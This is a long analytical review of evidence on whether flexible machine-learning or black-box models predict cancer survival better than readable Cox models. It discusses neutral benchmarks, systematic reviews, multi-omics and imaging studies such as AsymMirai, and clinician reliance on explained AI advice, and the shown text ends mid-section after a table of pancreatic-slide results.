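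In a 2025 experiment, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 223 dermatologists each classified 24 cases, first unaided and then with AI advice. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 3 percentage points, and incorrect advice lowered it by 7. At those rates, advice would have to be right more than 70 percent of the time to improve accuracy overall. Explanations would lower that threshold if they helped doctors reject wrong advice, but would raise it if they only made advice more persuasive.

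In some experiments, explanations improved people's decisions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but its participants received only correct advice, so they had no errors to catch. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* also included incorrect predictions and found that people without medical training made more accurate decisions about radiology reports when they saw explanations. This is better evidence, though it may not apply to specialists, who can check a prediction against their own knowledge.

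In the 2026 study *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, ten lung cancer specialists and ten other physicians, including general oncologists and doctors in training, each assessed ten real lung cancer cases from the study's test data. They predicted whether the disease would be brought under control, first unaided and then with a model's prediction and a SHAP explanation. Their sensitivity (the share of positive cases they identified) rose from 0.72 to 0.87 and their accuracy from 0.57 to 0.65, while their specificity (the share of negative cases they identified) fell slightly. Sensitivity rose among both specialists and non-specialists.

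Because the physicians received the prediction and the explanation together, nobody can tell which of them helped. The study also provides little evidence about black boxes. It used a logistic regression for disease control and a Cox model for survival, so the physicians saw post-hoc explanations of models they could have read directly.

A more informative experiment would give oncologists both accurate and inaccurate survival predictions, from a readable model and from a black box, with and without explanations. It could also borrow a check from *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, which showed clinicians randomly shuffled explanations of insulin doses without telling them. If doctors did equally well with real and shuffled explanations, the content of the explanations could not be what helped them.

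A more accurate prognosis may not change treatment. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, a randomised study from 2025, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues found that predictions of mortality risk made clinicians' prognoses more accurate but did not change their decisions about referring patients to palliative care or discussing patients' wishes for future care. The predictions came without explanations, and the researchers suggest testing in future experiments whether adding them changes decisions.

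## Whether flexible models rank patients better on clinical records

A clinical record is usually a table with one row per patient and columns for age, stage, grade and laboratory values. Rudin expects readable models to match black boxes on such data. The papers introducing DeepSurv, DeepHit and Cox-Time reported C-indexes about 0.01 to 0.11 higher than those of a plain Cox model on cancer data, but each team was promoting its own method. Researchers with no method to promote have mostly found smaller differences, at least in datasets of up to a few thousand patients.

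### The neutral benchmark

Burk and colleagues screened more than 120 public survival datasets and kept 34, each with at least 100 observed events and more patients than features. They compared 19 models: five classical regressions (including the Cox model), a single tree, four kinds of forest, five boosting methods, a support vector machine and three simple baselines. They invited the methods' developers to comment on the settings. When a model crashed or ran out of time, they gave it the score of a Kaplan–Meier curve, because leaving out failures would have favored the methods that failed most often.

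They then ranked the models on each dataset, averaged each model's ranks, and tested whether any average was significantly better than the Cox model's. None was, whether they tuned for Harrell's C-index or for the integrated Brier score. On the C-index, the Cox model came fifth. The four models ahead of it included another classical regression, the accelerated failure time model, in which each feature stretches or shortens survival by a fixed factor. On the Brier score, the Cox model came third, behind a type of forest and CoxBoost. CoxBoost builds up the weights of a Cox model in small steps, so it still produces a weighted sum that a person can read.

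"Not significantly better" is a weaker finding than "equally good". With 19 models and 34 datasets, a model has to rank about four places above Cox on average for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, because the test corrects for 18 comparisons. A forest that beat Cox slightly on most datasets could easily miss that threshold. Ranks also ignore the size of each lead, so a lead of 0.001 can count as much as one of 0.05. The benchmark is therefore good evidence against a large and consistent advantage for flexible models, but a small one could have gone undetected. Burk and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning did better on some individual datasets.

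Two models, XGBoost and a penalised Cox model, had significantly worse Brier scores than Cox. Many XGBoost runs failed with computational errors and were given Kaplan–Meier scores instead. Penalisation, which shrinks a model's weights, helps most when there are many features and few patients, and these datasets had few features.

The benchmark included no deep learning. In early trials, Burk and colleagues could not get networks such as DeepSurv and DeepHit to run reliably in their software. The 2026 journal version in *Bioinformatics* has 32 datasets instead of 34 and still no deep learning, as Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026) note in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*.

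### Adding neural networks and larger datasets

Dening and colleagues' own benchmark compares ten methods: a plain and a penalised Cox model, a random survival forest, two kinds of boosted trees, and five neural networks. The networks are DeepSurv, DeepHit, Cox-Time, CoxKAN (which can be reduced to a formula) and SurvTRACE (which uses the transformer design found in language models). The 49 datasets range from 26 to 100,000 rows and from 3 to 15,500 features. Some come from finance, engineering and commerce.

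The researchers used patients held back for tuning to choose each method's settings separately by three criteria: the highest Antolini C-index, the lowest integrated Brier score, and the smallest average error in predicted survival time. Ten methods, 49 datasets and three criteria make 1,470 experiments, some of which failed. Each experiment used five rotations of training and test data.

Dening and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results to separate the influences on the scores. The model gives each dataset its own baseline and adds effects for the method, the tuning criterion and measured properties of the dataset, such as its size and share of censored patients. For the C-index, the dataset baselines accounted for 67.4 percent of the variance, and all the other effects together accounted for 23 percent. Dening and colleagues conclude that the choice of algorithm seems less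 important for ranking patients, except in large datasets and those with many features.

That percentage can be high even when one model is consistently better. Suppose a Cox model scores 0.60 on one dataset and 0.80 on another, and a network scores 0.62 and 0.82. The dataset then explains 99 percent of the variance in scores, because the second disease is easier to predict. But a hospital has only one of these datasets, and the network scores 0.02 higher on either one. The percentage doesn't show whether that difference matters.

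Switching the tuning criterion changed a method's C-index by at most 0.011 but had a much larger effect on its predicted probabilities. When the researchers tuned XGBoost for the Brier score instead of the C-index, its Brier score improved by 0.083 with no measurable loss in ranking. SurvTRACE's Brier score improved by 0.068. Predictions of survival time also needed their own tuning. Models tuned for either of the other criteria beat a single Kaplan–Meier curve for everyone only about half the time, and tuning directly for time raised this to 72 percent.

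### What happens above 5,000 patients

The ranking of methods changed with the number of patients. When settings were chosen by Brier score, DeepHit ranked near the bottom on datasets with fewer than 5,000 rows and first on those with 5,000 or more. Dening and colleagues report that DeepHit, DeepSurv and XGBoost consistently beat the linear Cox models on large datasets, as supporters of flexible models had predicted.

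They also call the consensus that Cox models remain competitive "an artifact of narrow evaluation conventions". They argue that earlier benchmarks found no advantage for newer methods because they hardly tested the settings where an advantage was likely. Several included no neural networks, and one included three but did not tune them. Another tuned its networks, but its largest dataset had only 6,524 rows. Most of the benchmarks also tuned for a single measure or did not tune at all.

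The argument is only partly convincing. Burk and colleagues did leave out neural networks and use small datasets, but the criticism about tuning for one measure doesn't apply to them, because they tuned for both the C-index and the Brier score. Dening and colleagues themselves also recommend the penalised Cox model as a robust default, especially on small and mid-sized datasets, which is roughly the old consensus applied to a narrower range of data.

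The evidence from large datasets is also weaker than the rankings make it seem. Only nine of the 49 datasets have 5,000 rows or more. They include data on music subscribers, loans and hard drives, and only one is a cancer cohort. It has six features and covers 14,065 men with prostate cancer, 94 percent of whom are censored. A method that failed on a large dataset automatically received the worst rank there. Forests, boosted trees and Cox-Time all ran out of time or memory on some of these nine datasets, which would have improved DeepHit's average rank.

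A model's rank also doesn't show how large its lead is. In a preliminary run on 52,422 hard drives, the penalised Cox model had a C-index 6.4 percent better than boosted trees, and DeepSurv's was 7.4 percent better. DeepSurv therefore led the Cox model by only about 1 percent, and it took 2.25 hours while the Cox model took 7 minutes.

The two Cox models in the benchmark are linear, without curves or interactions. CoxKAN was the only readable model that could learn such patterns by itself. Dening and colleagues describe it as competitive, particularly for ranking, but it exceeded the 15-hour limit on four of the datasets with more than 10,000 rows. The benchmark therefore shows that flexible models can beat linear Cox models when data are plentiful, but it provides little evidence on whether they beat the best readable model.

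### Models that arrive already trained

The methods discussed so far all learn from the dataset at hand. A tabular foundation model instead learns beforehand from millions of artificial datasets, then predicts for new patients without further training. In *SurvPFN*, Böhm, Purucker and colleagues (2026) built a small one for survival data.

The training data come from a program that invents patients. For each artificial dataset, it creates a random web of causes and effects, which yields between two and ten features and a risk score η for every patient. It then draws each survival time from

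T = (1/λ) (−log U)^(1/k) exp(−η/k)

where U is a random number between 0 and 1, λ sets the overall rate of events, and k determines whether the hazard rises or falls over time. If k is 1, λ is 0.1 per year and U is 0.5, a patient with η = 0 survives 6.9 years. With the same luck, a patient whose η is log 2 has twice the hazard and survives half as long. In about half of the datasets, k varies from patient to patient, which makes survival curves cross. The program finally censors some patients, as a real study would.

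The network receives the records and outcomes of most patients in an artificial dataset and predicts survival for the rest. Its weights are adjusted slightly after each round of errors. After millions of datasets, it has learned a general procedure for predicting survival from a table of patients.

A researcher gives the network a real table of past patients, listing their features, their follow-up times and whether the event happened, along with the features of a new patient. In one pass, the network assigns a probability to each of 1,000 time intervals, which together give a survival curve. Its weights do not change, because the past patients are part of the input, like the text of a question given to a language model.

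Böhm and colleagues compared SurvPFN with a Cox model, a random survival forest, DeepSurv and another approach based on a foundation model, using 22 public datasets with at most 1,000 rows and ten features. The Cox model did best overall, but no pairwise difference was statistically significant. SurvPFN matched or slightly exceeded the other three on average.

SurvPFN can compete with models fitted to real patients despite being trained only on synthetic ones, which is impressive. But this gives a hospital choosing between a readable model and a black box no reason to give up the Cox model. SurvPFN has 4.4 million weights and produces no formula for the disease in question. Versions of it mostly beat the fitted models on the three smallest cohorts. One of these had only 26 patients, or about five in each of the five test sets, so its scores are very noisy.

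Böhm and colleagues expect larger foundation models to overtake the Cox model when there are more patients and features, but they did not test datasets that large. A rival model, Survival In-Context, has reportedly achieved promising C-indices on clinical datasets, but Böhm and colleagues could not include it because its developers had not yet released the code.

### Two reviews that disagree

Two systematic reviews of survival prediction in cancer, both published in late 2025, seemed to contradict each other. *Comparison of machine learning methods versus traditional Cox regression for survival prediction* (Huang, Bazzazzadehgan et al., 2025) reviewed 21 studies and found no advantage for machine learning. Across the seven studies it pooled, the difference in AUC or C-index was 0.01 in favour of machine learning, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.03. *A Systematic Review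 on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer* (O'Donnell, Cronin et al., 2025) compared 39 studies and found that machine learning performed better in every type of cancer except cervical.

Huang and colleagues estimated the average size of the difference, while O'Donnell and colleagues looked at which method scored higher. If machine learning led by 0.01 in every study, the first approach would give a difference of 0.01 and the second would show that machine learning always wins. A count also favored machine learning in *Application of machine learning in predicting survival outcomes involving real-world data*, an earlier review led by Yinan Huang and published in 2023. Of the 17 studies in it that made the comparison, 15 reported that machine learning did better.

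Counting wins also favours the approach with more models in the comparison. Suppose a random forest, a boosted model, a neural network and a Cox model are equally good, and chance decides which scores highest on the test patients. A machine-learning model will then come first three times out of four. Roughly half of the studies that O'Donnell and colleagues reviewed tested more than one machine-learning method.

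Pooling also has weaknesses. Huang and colleagues could include only the seven studies that reported confidence intervals, and these may have been more careful than the rest. The upper end of their interval, 0.03, is larger than many of the gains that developers of new methods report. They call their result a standardised difference, so it may not translate directly into points of C-index. An average over forests, boosted trees and networks could also obscure one method that does well.

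Combining AUCs with C-indices adds another difficulty. *Evaluating the Performance of Machine Learning Models*, a 2026 meta-analysis of breast cancer studies, warns that the two measures may not be fully equivalent. Most of the models it covers predicted only whether a woman would be alive after five years. Such a model has no straightforward way to include a patient who left the study after three years, because her status at five years is unknown.

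The reviews also covered different data. Huang and colleagues restricted theirs to observational studies. O'Donnell and colleagues started from 196 studies of all kinds, of which 70 used genetic or other molecular data and many used images. An advantage for flexible models on that mixture may not carry over to clinical records of age, stage and grade.

### How a lead can appear in print

The individual scores that O'Donnell and colleagues collected are more informative than the count of wins. Their praise for multi-task methods, which learn several related predictions at once, relies heavily on a 2023 study led by Zhenyuan Ning. In that study, the multi-task method came first in all ten cancer cohorts, which had between 295 and 539 patients each. Its C-index was higher than the Cox model's by an average of 0.156, while a random survival forest led the Cox model by only 0.036.

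A lead of 0.156 in every cancer would be extraordinary. But the Cox model scored 0.493 on the melanoma cohort, slightly worse than guessing, and a sensible Cox model with a few established risk factors should do better. A more likely explanation is that the analysts gave it uninformative features, or far too many for 367 patients.

The baseline Cox model's score can also vary a great deal between papers. Ning's study and another 2023 study, led by Zhangxin Zhao, each analysed 502 patients with brain cancer, very probably the same ones. The Cox model scored 0.676 in the first and 0.596 in the second, perhaps because the researchers used different features or different splits of the data. That gap of 0.08 is larger than most of the improvements that papers report over the Cox model.

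The comparison probably counts some patients twice, because four of its entries appear to come from only two datasets. The DeepSurv paper and a later paper on a competing network both use breast cancer cohorts of 1,980 and 2,232 patients, with almost identical Cox scores.

O'Donnell and colleagues found that new methods usually scored best in the papers that introduced them, and they suspect that biased study designs and selective publication are the cause. Researchers and journals have little reason to publish a result in which a new network loses to Cox regression. Most of the new methods have never appeared in another group's study. About a fifth of the 196 studies tested their models on outside patients, and 11 reported only how well the model fitted its training data.

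In nine studies, the researchers also selected features by their association with survival in all the patients before setting some patients aside for testing. The scores came out too high because the researchers had used the test patients' data to choose the features. In another 13 studies, it was unclear when the researchers had selected the features.

Simulations could in principle settle whether flexible models rank patients better, because the researcher knows the true pattern. *A scoping methodological review of simulation studies* found ten articles that compared Cox models with machine learning on simulated survival data. Eight tested curved effects or effects that change over time, and none of the eight included those effects in the Cox model. These eight show only that a Cox model misses patterns it has no terms for, which is already accepted. A fairer simulation would have an analyst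 who doesn't know the true pattern search for the missing terms, as they would with real patient data.

Results from the large registry cohorts in O'Donnell and colleagues' collection are less affected by chance. A 2021 study led by Shengqiang Chi compared the same methods on four of these cohorts.

| Cancer | Patients | Cox model | Random survival forest | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 154,401 | 0.791 | 0.801 | 0.809 |
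| Colorectal | 11,098 | 0.771 | 0.774 | 0.782 |
| Lung | 28,927 | 0.707 | 0.694 | 0.728 |
| Prostate | 181,249 | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.805 |

The deep network leads the Cox model in all four cohorts, by between 0.004 and 0.021. The forest leads by at most 0.010 and does worse than the Cox model on lung cancer. These results fit Dening and colleagues' finding that networks do better with more patients, but the network's lead is smallest in the largest cohort, so size is not the only influence. Other registry studies found larger gaps. A network led by 0.036 among 16,608 patients with lung cancer, and in a study of 128,061 patients with colorectal cancer, a machine-learning model scored 0.898 and the Cox model 0.731. That last gap is fifteen times the one Chi's group found for the same disease. Both it and XGBoost's lead of about 0.09 in the Netherlands registry would need an independent check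 before anyone relied on them.

### A lead of 0.375

Tun, Naing and colleagues reported one of the largest gaps between a flexible model and Cox regression in *Explainable Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Progression-Free Survival in Prostate Cancer* (October 2026). They studied 212 men treated at Brunei's national cancer centre and predicted how long each would live without his cancer progressing. The Cox model had a C-index of 0.531 and the random survival forest 0.906. They conclude that tree-based methods "substantially outperform" Cox regression.

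The data contain only 45 events, and the researchers set aside 20 percent of the men, about 42, for testing. All four C-indices match multiples of 1/32 to three decimals, which suggests that the test set contained little information.

| Model | C-index | Pairs in the right order, out of 32 | Integrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox model | 0.531 | 17 | 0.0527 |
| Neural network | 0.719 | 23 | 0.0887 |
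| Boosted trees | 0.844 | 27 | 0.0590 |
| Random survival forest | 0.906 | 29 | 0.0698 |

Four unrelated scores would hardly ever fit this pattern by chance. The comparison almost certainly rests on 32 comparable pairs, and the forest ordered 12 more of them correctly than the Cox model did. The AUCs follow a similar pattern, since the four-year values are all multiples of 1/17 and the five-year values are all multiples of 1/12.

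The 32 pairs are also not independent. Two men whose cancer progressed, each compared with 16 others, would be enough to produce all of them. A model that badly misjudged one of those two men could rank half the pairs wrongly. Tun and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are probably optimistic because there were so few events, and they call for tests on patients from outside the study.

The models did not receive the same data either. Tun and colleagues gave the forest, the boosted trees and the network extra features, which another neural network had produced by condensing each man's history of treatments and laboratory results. They describe the Cox model as using only clinical features. If the extra features carry useful information, they explain part of the forest's lead.

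Those features may also have included information about the outcome the forest was predicting. The article says that the time to progression "served as the primary temporal input" to the condensing network, but then says that the event and its timing were used only for indexing. If the time to progression did enter the network, the forest was predicting an outcome that had been used to create its inputs. The description is too ambiguous to tell whether it did.

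The Cox model had the best Brier score of the four. This is weak evidence in its favour, because when few patients have the event, a model can get a low Brier score by predicting that almost nobody will. The study cannot show which model is better. Its SHAP analysis identifies blood sodium and a liver enzyme as among the main drivers of risk, but the analysis explains a forest model whose accuracy is not yet known.

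Small datasets often produce extreme scores. *Performance of Machine Learning Models for Prognosis Prediction*, a 2026 review of oral cancer, found AUCs for overall survival from 0.60 to 1.00. The near-perfect ones came mostly from small datasets without outside testing. Most models tested on independent patients had AUCs between 0.80 and 0.90.

### The same question with 1,965 patients

Spreafico, Hazewinkel and colleagues ran a much more solid comparison in *Machine Learning versus Cox Models for Predicting Overall Survival* (2024). The data came from EURAMOS-1, an international trial in osteosarcoma, a bone cancer that mainly affects children and young adults. Of the 1,965 patients, 466 died during the study. Every model received the same eight features, chosen on clinical grounds: age, sex, the tumour's location and volume, how completely the surgeon had removed it, whether it had spread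 to the lungs or elsewhere, and how well it had responded to chemotherapy.

They tried 10,108 combinations of settings for the random survival forest and 50 for a neural network. They also fitted a plain Cox model and an extended one in which some effects could change over time. The C-indices below are from 393 patients held back for testing.

| Model | C-index |
|---|---|
| Plain Cox model | 0.717 |
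| Extended Cox model | 0.719 |
| Random survival forest | 0.719 |
| Neural network | 0.712 |

The Brier scores were similar too, and all four models were well calibrated.

The plain Cox model wrongly assumed that every hazard ratio stayed constant over time. In these data, the effects of age, response to chemotherapy, and a tumour in the upper thigh or upper arm all changed, which a forest can detect. For each year since surgery, the extended model multiplies each of these three hazard ratios by a fixed factor of its own. For example, a hazard ratio that started at 3, with a yearly factor of 0.8, would fall to about 1.5 after three years. Allowing for these changes raised the C-index by only 0.002, and the forest improved on the plain Cox model by no more than that.

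Although the correction barely improved the ranking of patients, it changed how important age appeared to be. Age was among the weakest predictors in the plain Cox model, the forest and the network, but the second strongest in the extended Cox model. An oncologist could learn something from that difference.

The test set had 393 patients, of whom about 93 died, so differences this small could be due to chance. In the Scottish study of falls, which had roughly 1,900 falls in its test set, the difference between two versions of a Cox model was uncertain by ±0.003. Uncertainty shrinks with about the square root of the number of events, so with 93 deaths it would be around ±0.014. It is probably higher when comparing a forest with a Cox model, because their predictions agree less closely than those of two Cox models. Spreafico and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with a true lead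 of 0.01 for either model, but not one close to the size of the gap in the Brunei study.

EURAMOS-1 is typical of a good clinical dataset in its size and short list of features, and its result agrees with Burk and colleagues' benchmark and Huang and colleagues' pooled estimate. The case for flexible models is stronger in registries with tens of thousands of patients, where they could plausibly lead a linear Cox model by 0.01 to 0.04. The large comparisons left nonlinear terms and interactions out of the Cox model, so it is still unknown how much of that lead would remain if a few were included.

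### Measuring the gap on one's own data

Since the answer varies so much between datasets, a hospital or registry can test both kinds of model on its own records. The R package survcompare, by Diana Shamsutdinova and Daniel Stahl, automates the comparison. It fits a Cox model, with or without a penalty, and a random survival forest. It can also combine the two by giving the Cox model's prediction to the forest as an extra feature, so that the forest needs to learn only what the Cox model missed.

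The package tunes the models on one part of the data and tests them on another, in rotation, then repeats the procedure with new random splits. It reports each model's C-index, Brier score and calibration, and tests statistically whether the combined model beats the Cox model alone.

Suppose the Cox model scores 0.700 and the combined model 0.715. The difference of 0.015 estimates how much nonlinear effects and interactions improve the ranking in these data. The analyst can look for these effects with a method such as SHAP, which Yan and colleagues used, and add the most important ones to the Cox model. Repeating the comparison then shows how much of the gain an interpretable model recovers.

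The second comparison is biased toward the Cox model if the analyst chose the new terms by looking at all the patients, the same mistake O'Donnell and colleagues found in nine studies. The analyst has to select the terms separately within each training set. Repeating the splits doesn't create new patients, so a hospital with 200 patients and 40 deaths may get an interval that runs from a clear loss to a clear gain. Under Rudin's rule, which puts the burden of proof on the black box, that hospital would keep the Cox model.

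## Whether the answer changes with molecular data and images

A Cox model based on a clinical record uses perhaps ten features, most of which doctors already knew to be useful. Laboratory analysis of a tumour can produce 100,000 measurements, and a digital image of a tissue slide contains far more numbers. Nobody can pick out the important ones by hand, so one might expect flexible models to have their largest advantage with these data.

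A study that adds new data and a neural network at the same time cannot tell which of them improved the predictions. Suppose a Cox model has a C-index of 0.65 on clinical features and 0.70 when it also receives the activity of some genes, while a network given all the same features scores 0.71. The total improvement is

0.71 − 0.65 = (0.70 − 0.65) + (0.71 − 0.70) = 0.05 + 0.01

The genes are worth 0.05 and the network is worth 0.01. Only the 0.01 is lost by insisting on a readable model.

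### More features than patients

*Large-scale benchmark study of survival prediction methods using multi-omics data* (Herrmann, Probst and colleagues, 2020) tested how much molecular data improve survival prediction. It used 18 datasets from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour samples, each covering one type of cancer. The datasets have between 35 and 735 patients and more than 90,000 features. Most features describe how many copies of each stretch of DNA the tumour carries or how active each gene is. Only 5 to 11 are clinical, such as age and stage.

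The researchers compared a plain Cox model given only the clinical features with 11 methods given all the features. The table shows Uno's C-index for some of them, averaged over the 18 cancers.

| Model | How it treats clinical features | C-index |
|---|---|---|
| Block forest | As a separate group | 0.620 |
| Cox model | Uses nothing else | 0.618 |
| CoxBoost | Always includes them | 0.618 |
| Random survival forest | Mixes them with the rest | 0.567 |
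| CoxBoost | Mixes them with the rest | 0.552 |
| Lasso | Mixes them with the rest | 0.546 |

Block forest is a random survival forest that accounts for which group each feature belongs to. Its lead of 0.002 over the Cox model could easily be due to chance (p = 0.86). Even this lead may be slightly overstated, because some of the researchers had helped develop block forest, and its developers had chosen that version using mostly the same cancers.

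The methods that mixed all the features together did worse than the Cox model, although they had all of its information and much more. The lasso, a Cox model with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, typically selected no clinical features. A useful feature is easy to lose among so many others. Suppose age is linked to survival strongly enough that a useless feature has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of looking at least as good. Among 100,000 useless features, about 50 will look at least as good as age.

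Requiring CoxBoost to include the clinical features raised its C-index from 0.552 to 0.618. The resulting models had 13 features on average, eight of them clinical, which is few enough for a doctor to read.

Molecular data did help in some cancers. Among 419 patients with lower-grade glioma, a type of brain tumour, the clinical Cox model scored 0.652 and the best method using molecular data scored 0.749. Picking the best of 11 methods exaggerates the gain, but the five methods that mixed all the features together still averaged 0.721. The best of those five was a form of boosting that adds up linear terms into a weighted sum like a Cox model's, so a readable type of model could use the molecular data. Gains of a similar size in colon cancer and leukaemia are much less certain, because those datasets contain only 17 and 14 deaths.

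Herrmann and colleagues did not test neural networks, but there is a general reason to doubt that networks would have done better. Suppose one patient's activities for two genes are 1 and 2, and another patient's are 2 and 1. Weights of −1 and 2 give the patients risk scores of 3 and 0, while weights of 2 and −1 give them scores of 0 and 3. So some weighted sum ranks the two correctly, whichever patient died first.

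The same holds for 700 patients and 100,000 genes, barring coincidences such as two patients with identical values. A weighted sum is already flexible enough to rank its training patients perfectly. It is harder to find, among countless perfect fits, one that also works for new patients, and each death provides only a little information about which one does. In the breast cancer dataset, 72 women died. A network with 41 units in its first layer, as DeepSurv had for one set of breast cancer patients, would have about 4 million weights in that layer, or 57,000 for every death. Some genes probably interact, but 72 deaths are far too few to find the pairs that do among 5 billion possible pairs.

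Later results come from SurvBoard, a public benchmark with 21 cohorts from the same atlas and up to seven kinds of data per patient. It fixes the split between training and test patients, so developers cannot choose a favourable one. In *Multimodality Stacking with Blockwise missing values*, Boussena, Monville and colleagues (2026) used it to test a method called MSB. MSB fits a random survival forest and a boosted model to each kind of data, then combines all their risk scores in a final model. A patient with no gene-activity data therefore lacks two scores instead of thousands of features.

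MSB had the best median C-index (Antolini's version) in a comparison with 12 other models. A variant that also learned from patients missing some types of data ranked first on both the C-index and the integrated Brier score. MSB's developers ran the comparison, and the ranks don't show how large its lead was. MSB is too complex for a person to follow how it reaches a prediction, but it is not a deep network. Boussena and colleagues argue that deep models designed for such incomplete data need more patients than a single clinical study usually has.

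They also applied MSB to 437 patients with advanced lung cancer who received immunotherapy. The study included 378 biomarkers from eight sources, including detailed profiles of the immune cells inside the tumour. The strongest predictors of how long a patient lived without the cancer progressing were clinical features, ordinary blood tests and PD-L1, a protein that pathologists routinely measure in lung tumours. These predicted it at least as well as the more invasive profiling did, and a Cox model could use them.

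### Named concepts between the genes and the risk

A flexible model can be forced to pass its information through a step that doctors can read. In a concept bottleneck model, a network first converts the raw features into scores for named concepts, such as how fast the tumour's cells are dividing. The model then computes the risk from those scores alone. If the last step is a Cox model, the hazard is

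h(t | x) = h₀(t) exp(b₁c₁(x) + b₂c₂(x) + …)

where cⱼ(x) is the network's score for concept j. The training data have to include values for the concepts, and training penalises wrong concept scores as well as poor survival predictions.

Suppose cell division has a weight of 0.4 and the network gives a patient a cell division score of 2. This multiplies the hazard by exp(0.8), or about 2.2. If a laboratory test shows that the score should be 1, the doctor can correct it, and the factor falls to about 1.5. The doctor can't make this correction in an ordinary network because it has no separate score for cell division.

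Kirpichenko, Utkin and colleagues (2025), in *Survival Concept-Based Learning Models*, designed SurvCBM to handle censored survival times, which they say existing concept-based methods did not do. Borole, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can interpretability and accuracy coexist in cancer survival analysis?*, developed ConSurv, a concept bottleneck model for gene activity and clinical data from patients with breast cancer. They report that it is as accurate as the leading models and gives a biologically meaningful explanation for each prediction.

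Borole and colleagues' assumption that neural networks predict much better than Cox models is doubtful for gene activity data from few patients. A bottleneck model could match every other network and still predict no better than a Cox model with good clinical features, so the comparison with the Cox model matters most.

A bottleneck also may not restrict the model to the concepts. If the network learns to predict concepts and survival together, the concept scores can encode other information. For example, two tumours whose cells divide equally fast may receive cell-division scores of 1.50 and 1.52 because the network has detected something else that affects survival, but the doctor would read both scores as measures of cell division alone.

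Researchers can check for such leaks by replacing the network's scores with laboratory measurements of the same concepts. If the measurements are reliable and the predictions get much worse, the scores probably contained information beyond the concepts they are named after. Preventing leaks may reduce accuracy, because the model can no longer use information in the genes that the chosen concepts do not cover. Even without leaks, nobody can follow how the network turns data on thousands of genes into a concept score.

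### One readable signal in a mammogram

Researchers have directly measured how a more interpretable design affects accuracy on mammograms. Mirai, a neural network, uses a screening mammogram to estimate a patient's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years. Because it predicts who will get cancer rather than who will survive it, the comparison is only indirect evidence about prognosis.

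In *AsymMirai* (2024), Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, with Rudin as one of the two senior researchers, investigated what Mirai responds to. They replaced the images of one breast with mirror images of the other, so that the two sides matched exactly. Mirai then predicted a low risk every time, even when the images showed a lesion that needed attention, so it was evidently relying on differences between the breasts.

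They built AsymMirai to use only this signal.

1. Mirai's own image-reading layers convert the four standard images, two views of each breast, into learned features.
2. For each view, AsymMirai measures how much the features of the left and right breast differ at each location.
3. It takes the largest difference in each view and averages the two to get the risk score.

The software also draws a box around the location with the largest difference. Mirai instead passes the features to a second network, which can combine them in almost any way.

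The study included 210,067 screening mammograms from 81,824 patients. The comparison used only patients whose mammograms were not in AsymMirai's training data, with 16,314 patients for the one-year predictions and 5,419 for the five-year predictions.

| Years ahead | AUC, AsymMirai | AUC, Mirai |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

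The one-year figures partly reflect detection, because some of those cancers may already have been present.

Donnelly and colleagues found that AsymMirai performed slightly worse than Mirai, and a direct test of the difference was significant at one year (p = 0.002) and at five (p < 0.001). They conclude that the two models performed similarly and note that the confidence intervals overlap. At five years, the interval is 0.63 to 0.69 for AsymMirai and 0.68 to 0.74 for Mirai. The direct test is more informative than the overlap because both models scored the same patients.

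The result can therefore also be read as a measure of the accuracy lost to transparency. Given one patient who will develop cancer within five years and one who will not, Mirai assigns the higher risk to the patient who will develop cancer 71% of the time, compared with 66% for AsymMirai and 50% for guessing. AsymMirai thus loses 5 of the 21 percentage points that Mirai gains over guessing, or almost a quarter. The loss also varied between groups. AsymMirai's five-year AUC was lower than Mirai's by 0.04 for white patients (0.70 against 0.74), by 0.07 for African American patients (0.61 against 0.68), and by only 0.01 for patients under 50.

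The gap is specific to this design. AsymMirai uses a single signal, and its scores have a correlation of only about 0.7 with Mirai's, so Mirai probably uses other information. An interpretable model that added other visible signs might recover some of the loss. However, AsymMirai keeps Mirai's deep front end, so a radiologist can see where the breasts differ most but not what the learned features there represent. A model that people could follow all the way from the pixels to the score might lose more than 0.05.

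AsymMirai is less accurate than Mirai, but it lets a radiologist spot some false alarms. Donnelly and colleagues show three patients who did not develop cancer but received a moderate or high score from AsymMirai. The boxes pointed to a breast implant missing from one image, a badly positioned breast and harmless calcium deposits, so a radiologist could have discounted all three scores. Mirai correctly gave the patient with the implant a low risk, but it ranked the other two at the 84th and 95th percentiles, and nothing in its output indicated why.

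The study's most impressive figure is a three-year AUC of 0.92 in 183 patients for whom AsymMirai highlighted the same tissue from one screening to the next. They came from a group of 549, only five of whom developed cancer. An AUC based on so few cancers is very uncertain and is not evidence that AsymMirai can outperform Mirai.

### Slides of pancreatic tumours

*A Multimodal Dataset for Survival Prediction in Resected Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma* (Nguyen, Tettey and colleagues, 2026) presents tissue slides and records from 302 patients who had surgery for pancreatic cancer in Göttingen, Germany. During follow-up, 253 of them died. The seven clinical variables were age, sex, tumour grade, two components of stage, whether the surgeon had removed the whole tumour, and the share of examined lymph nodes that contained cancer.

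A slide is too large for a network to process at once, so the researchers cut each one into patches. CONCH, a network already trained on other pathology images and text, converted each patch into 512 numbers. A second network gave more weight to the patches that seemed most relevant and predicted survival in six-month steps. For comparison, the researchers averaged the patches' numbers and used the averages in a ridge-penalised Cox model. To combine slides with clinical data, they wrote the clinical variables out as text and used CONCH to convert the text into numbers too.

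They tested every model on the same five random splits of the patients, with 75 patients in each test set. These are the average C-indices.

| Input | Ridge Cox model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Seven clinical variables | 0.649 | 0.599 |
| Clinical variables and two gene mutations | 0.652 | 0.589 |
| The same variables and mutations, as text | 0.538 | 0.548 |
| Slides | 0.570 | 0.603 |
| Slides and text | 0.594 | 0.619 |

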